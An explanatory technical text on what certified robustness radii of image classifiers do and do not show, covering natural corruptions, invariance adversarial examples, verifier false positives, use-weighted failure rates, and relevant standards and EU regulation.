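Everyday changes to an image are often far larger than a certified radius. Moving a handwritten digit by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which is a change of 1 in ℓ∞. The largest radius in common use for MNIST is about 0.3. Halving the contrast around mid-grey changes a black pixel by 0.25, about eight times the usual CIFAR limit of 8/255.

However, a large change can be harmless. In the example network at (0, 0.5), raising both inputs by the same amount, like a change in brightness, produces a tie only when the increase reaches 0.75, and lowering them never does. Multiplying both inputs by a common factor, like a change in contrast, produces a tie only at a factor of 4, which moves the second input by 1.5. Both distances exceed the ℓ∞ radius of 0.625. For a transformation with one or two known parameters, verifying a range of those parameters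 directly is therefore better, as VHAGaR does for brightness and rotation.

Networks trained to resist small perturbations might also handle other changes better. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) tested this on MNIST-C, a version of the digit data with 15 types of corruption. It compared ordinary, adversarial and certified training, and did not train any network on the corruptions. Certified training improved on ordinary training for many corruptions, but both certified and adversarial training failed on brightness, possibly because a network trained to ignore changes of up to 0.3 treats faint pixels as background and so confuses a brightened background with ink.

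The type of robust training also affected which corruptions a network handled well. Certified training did better when the images showed only the edges of the digits, and adversarial training did better with added stripes. The ranking of networks by certified accuracy was not strongly related to their ranking on corrupted images, and changing the training radius from 0.1 to 0.3 usually made little difference. The network with the highest certified accuracy may therefore not be the best choice for images affected by bad weather or a dirty lens.

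Results on photographs are also mixed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that adversarial training improved average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and did especially well on blur. But under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. Training with random noise had a similarly uneven effect on an ImageNet classifier, as the table shows. Each figure in the table is the accuracy averaged over five levels of severity.

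| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Zoom blur | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

The image file format also affected accuracy. On the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network was 57% accurate when Ford and colleagues added the noise in memory, but 10% accurate on the benchmark's published JPEG files, which look almost the same to a person. A reliability test therefore needs to include the compression and other processing the deployed system will use.

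*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural changes among models of the same architecture. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) offers a theory of when this trade-off occurs. In its setting, the training data contain a misleading cue, such as a background that usually appears with one class, and the cue no longer helps on the test data. Adversarial perturbations in training can make the network more or less robust to this shift, depending on how clearly the features separate the classes and how strongly the cue correlates with the class in training.

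There is probably no general rule linking a network's radius to its reliability in use. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes the point that features that tiny adversarial perturbations can destroy are not necessarily fragile under other changes. A network that uses them may therefore have a small radius and still cope well with blur or a different scanner.

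Summaries of these tests can also favour the less accurate network. Mao and colleagues divide accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports the relative loss of accuracy alongside the accuracy itself. If one network falls from 95% to 76% and another from 80% to 68%, the second has the smaller relative loss, 15% instead of 20%. But it is less accurate on both clean and corrupted images, so a user needs the accuracy figures as well.

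A radius is even less informative about new images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* includes tests on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs with the same classes as CIFAR-10. A new photograph of a cat is not a small perturbation of an old one, so a certificate for the old image does not cover it. One can certify the new image too, but only testing against correct labels can show how often the network recognises such images.

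### Changes that should alter the label

A larger radius is not always better. If a perturbation turns an image of a 3 into a 5, a classifier that still answers 3 is wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such an input an invariance adversarial example in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer while the true label stays the same.

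Suppose that in the example network the true class becomes B once x1 reaches 0.4. The input (0.5, 0.5) then belongs to class B, but the network gives class B a score of only 1 and chooses A. This input is 0.5 away from (0, 0.5), within the exact radius of 0.625. A verifier would correctly prove that the network chooses A there, even though A is the wrong class. The radius within which the network should keep choosing A around (0, 0.5) is at most 0.4.

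Tramèr and colleagues built real examples by altering MNIST digits. For each digit, an automated search found the closest image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the digit's pixels to be closer to that image, within the permitted ℓ∞ distance. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

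| Largest change per pixel | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One tested network had a proof of at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. The network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automated examples at that distance, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. On the hand-made examples, they matched on 12%. The proof was mathematically correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change of up to 0.4 alters what an image shows.

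Networks trained to resist larger perturbations agreed with people less often on these examples. Among the examples at radius 0.3 that had changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. Rotating and shifting the training images helped, but the networks trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary one.

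Such networks can still score well on the usual test set because it contains few images between classes. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than mid-grey. In MNIST, this count is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, and small changes to the pixels hardly affect it, but it does not define an 8. Training for a large radius rewards a network for using such clues.

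At the smaller radii common for photographs, the problem is probably less severe, though it has no sharp limit. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. They also show that replacing a small object in an ImageNet photograph can require an ℓ2 change no larger than random noise that a person would ignore. No single radius in a standard norm can include the noise and exclude the replacement.

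The opposite problem is a verifier reporting an error that a person would not regard as one. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examined counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found at small radii, from 0.03 to 0.05. Some of the original digits were ambiguous. If a digit looks like both a 0 and a 6, a network that changes its answer from one to the other has not made a clear mistake.

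They used a group of other networks in place of human experts and accepted any label that about 30% of the group chose. Their headline false-positive rates, 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, each match the results for one network at one radius. Across all the networks and radii they list, the rates are 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

A manual check of the one MNIST network found more false positives. By the paper's counts, they made up 79 of its 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%, although the text gives 12.86%. Afzal and colleagues then restricted the verifier to counterexamples whose new label the group of networks had not chosen for the original image. This cut the false-positive rate for that network to 3.2%, but it could also hide real errors, because networks trained on similar data may all make the same mistake.

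A small radius may be harmless if the image is ambiguous, while a large radius around a clear image may mean that the network keeps the same classification after changes that should alter it. Inspecting the nearest adversarial example and some of the most distant inputs inside the certified region can help determine whether a larger average radius is an improvement.

### Weighting failures by expected use

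Reliability engineers usually want the probability that the next input causes a failure. Zhao, Huang and colleagues estimate this by dividing the input space into small cells. Each cell has a probability of use, and a failure rate for inputs that land in it. The overall failure rate is

λ = Σ (probability of using cell i) × (failure rate in cell i).

Suppose three cells account for 70%, 29% and 1% of use and have failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 50%. The overall failure rate is 0.07% + 0.29% + 0.5% = 0.86%. The rarest cell contributes more than half of the failures, so improving it would help most. A plain average of the three rates would be about 17%, because it gives that cell far too much weight.

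To apply the formula, Zhao and colleagues make the cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same true label. They estimate each cell's probability of use by fitting a smooth density curve to data, and its failure rate from random inputs within the cell. The table compares their estimates with the error on an ordinary test set. The first three data sets contain points in a square.

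| Data | Test error | Average cell failure, unweighted | Estimated failure rate, weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse synthetic data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense synthetic data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The estimates for the first two data sets look too optimistic. If the test points represent future use, as the method assumes, the test error estimates the same failure rate, but it is about four times as high for the first data set and about ten times as high for the second. One likely cause is that many cells contain no labelled point. In those cells, the method treats the network's most common answer as the true label, so a cell that the network gets entirely wrong counts as having no errors.

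The confidence limits may also be too narrow. For the main example, Zhao and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, but their formula gives about 0.88% with the variance they report. The published limit matches the formula only if the column labelled as variance contains standard deviations.

For images, there are far too many cells to examine. Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells and checked only the most frequently used. They then measured failures in small regions around full-size images from each cell. They gave no margin of error for these results, which are best read as a demonstration of the method.

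A certified radius can replace sampling in this calculation. If a proof covers an entire cell and the label is correct, that cell's failure rate is zero. If the proof covers only part of a cell, a cautious estimate counts everything outside that part as a failure. If proofs fully cover correctly labelled cells that make up 97% of use, the overall failure rate is at most 3%.

But partial coverage is of little use for images. In two dimensions, a certified square 90% as wide as its cell covers 81% of the cell's area. With 784 inputs, the same proportion covers only about 10⁻³⁶ of the cell's volume, and the cautious failure rate is practically 100%. The cells must therefore be no larger than the certified regions, so even more of them are needed. Even then, many proofs would not finish for large networks.

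How a classifier is expected to be used can also guide the search for errors. Zhao, Huang and colleagues propose looking first for adversarial examples that are reasonably likely to occur in operation (*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, 2021). They argue that testers otherwise waste effort on unrealistic examples, and that removing those would barely improve reliability.

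Weighting by use is unsuitable when someone may attack the system, because an attacker can choose a rare input every time. The calculation also assumes that successive inputs are independent. If a self-driving car's camera produces 30 frames a second and the network misreads a sign in one frame, it will probably misread the same sign in the next. The chance of a dangerous failure on a whole journey may therefore be a more useful measure for the car than the failure rate per image.

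### Standards and law

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in August 2023, covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. One property it describes is stability, which means that the output stays the same over a specified range of inputs. A certified radius is evidence of stability. The standard explains how to choose and apply formal methods, but it leaves the range of inputs to the user and does not set a minimum radius.

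Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from their environment. Where appropriate, their security measures must also address adversarial examples. The article does not prescribe a norm, a radius or a formal proof. A provider could therefore offer a certified radius as supporting evidence, but would still have to show that the system is accurate and tolerates realistic faults.

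These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 15 mostly does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves them to rules for their own sectors.

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published non-binding guidance on machine learning in aviation. The agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to verify that the trained model is stable throughout them. Robustness in adverse conditions is a separate objective, so a radius measured around normal inputs would not be enough. In November 2025, the agency proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.
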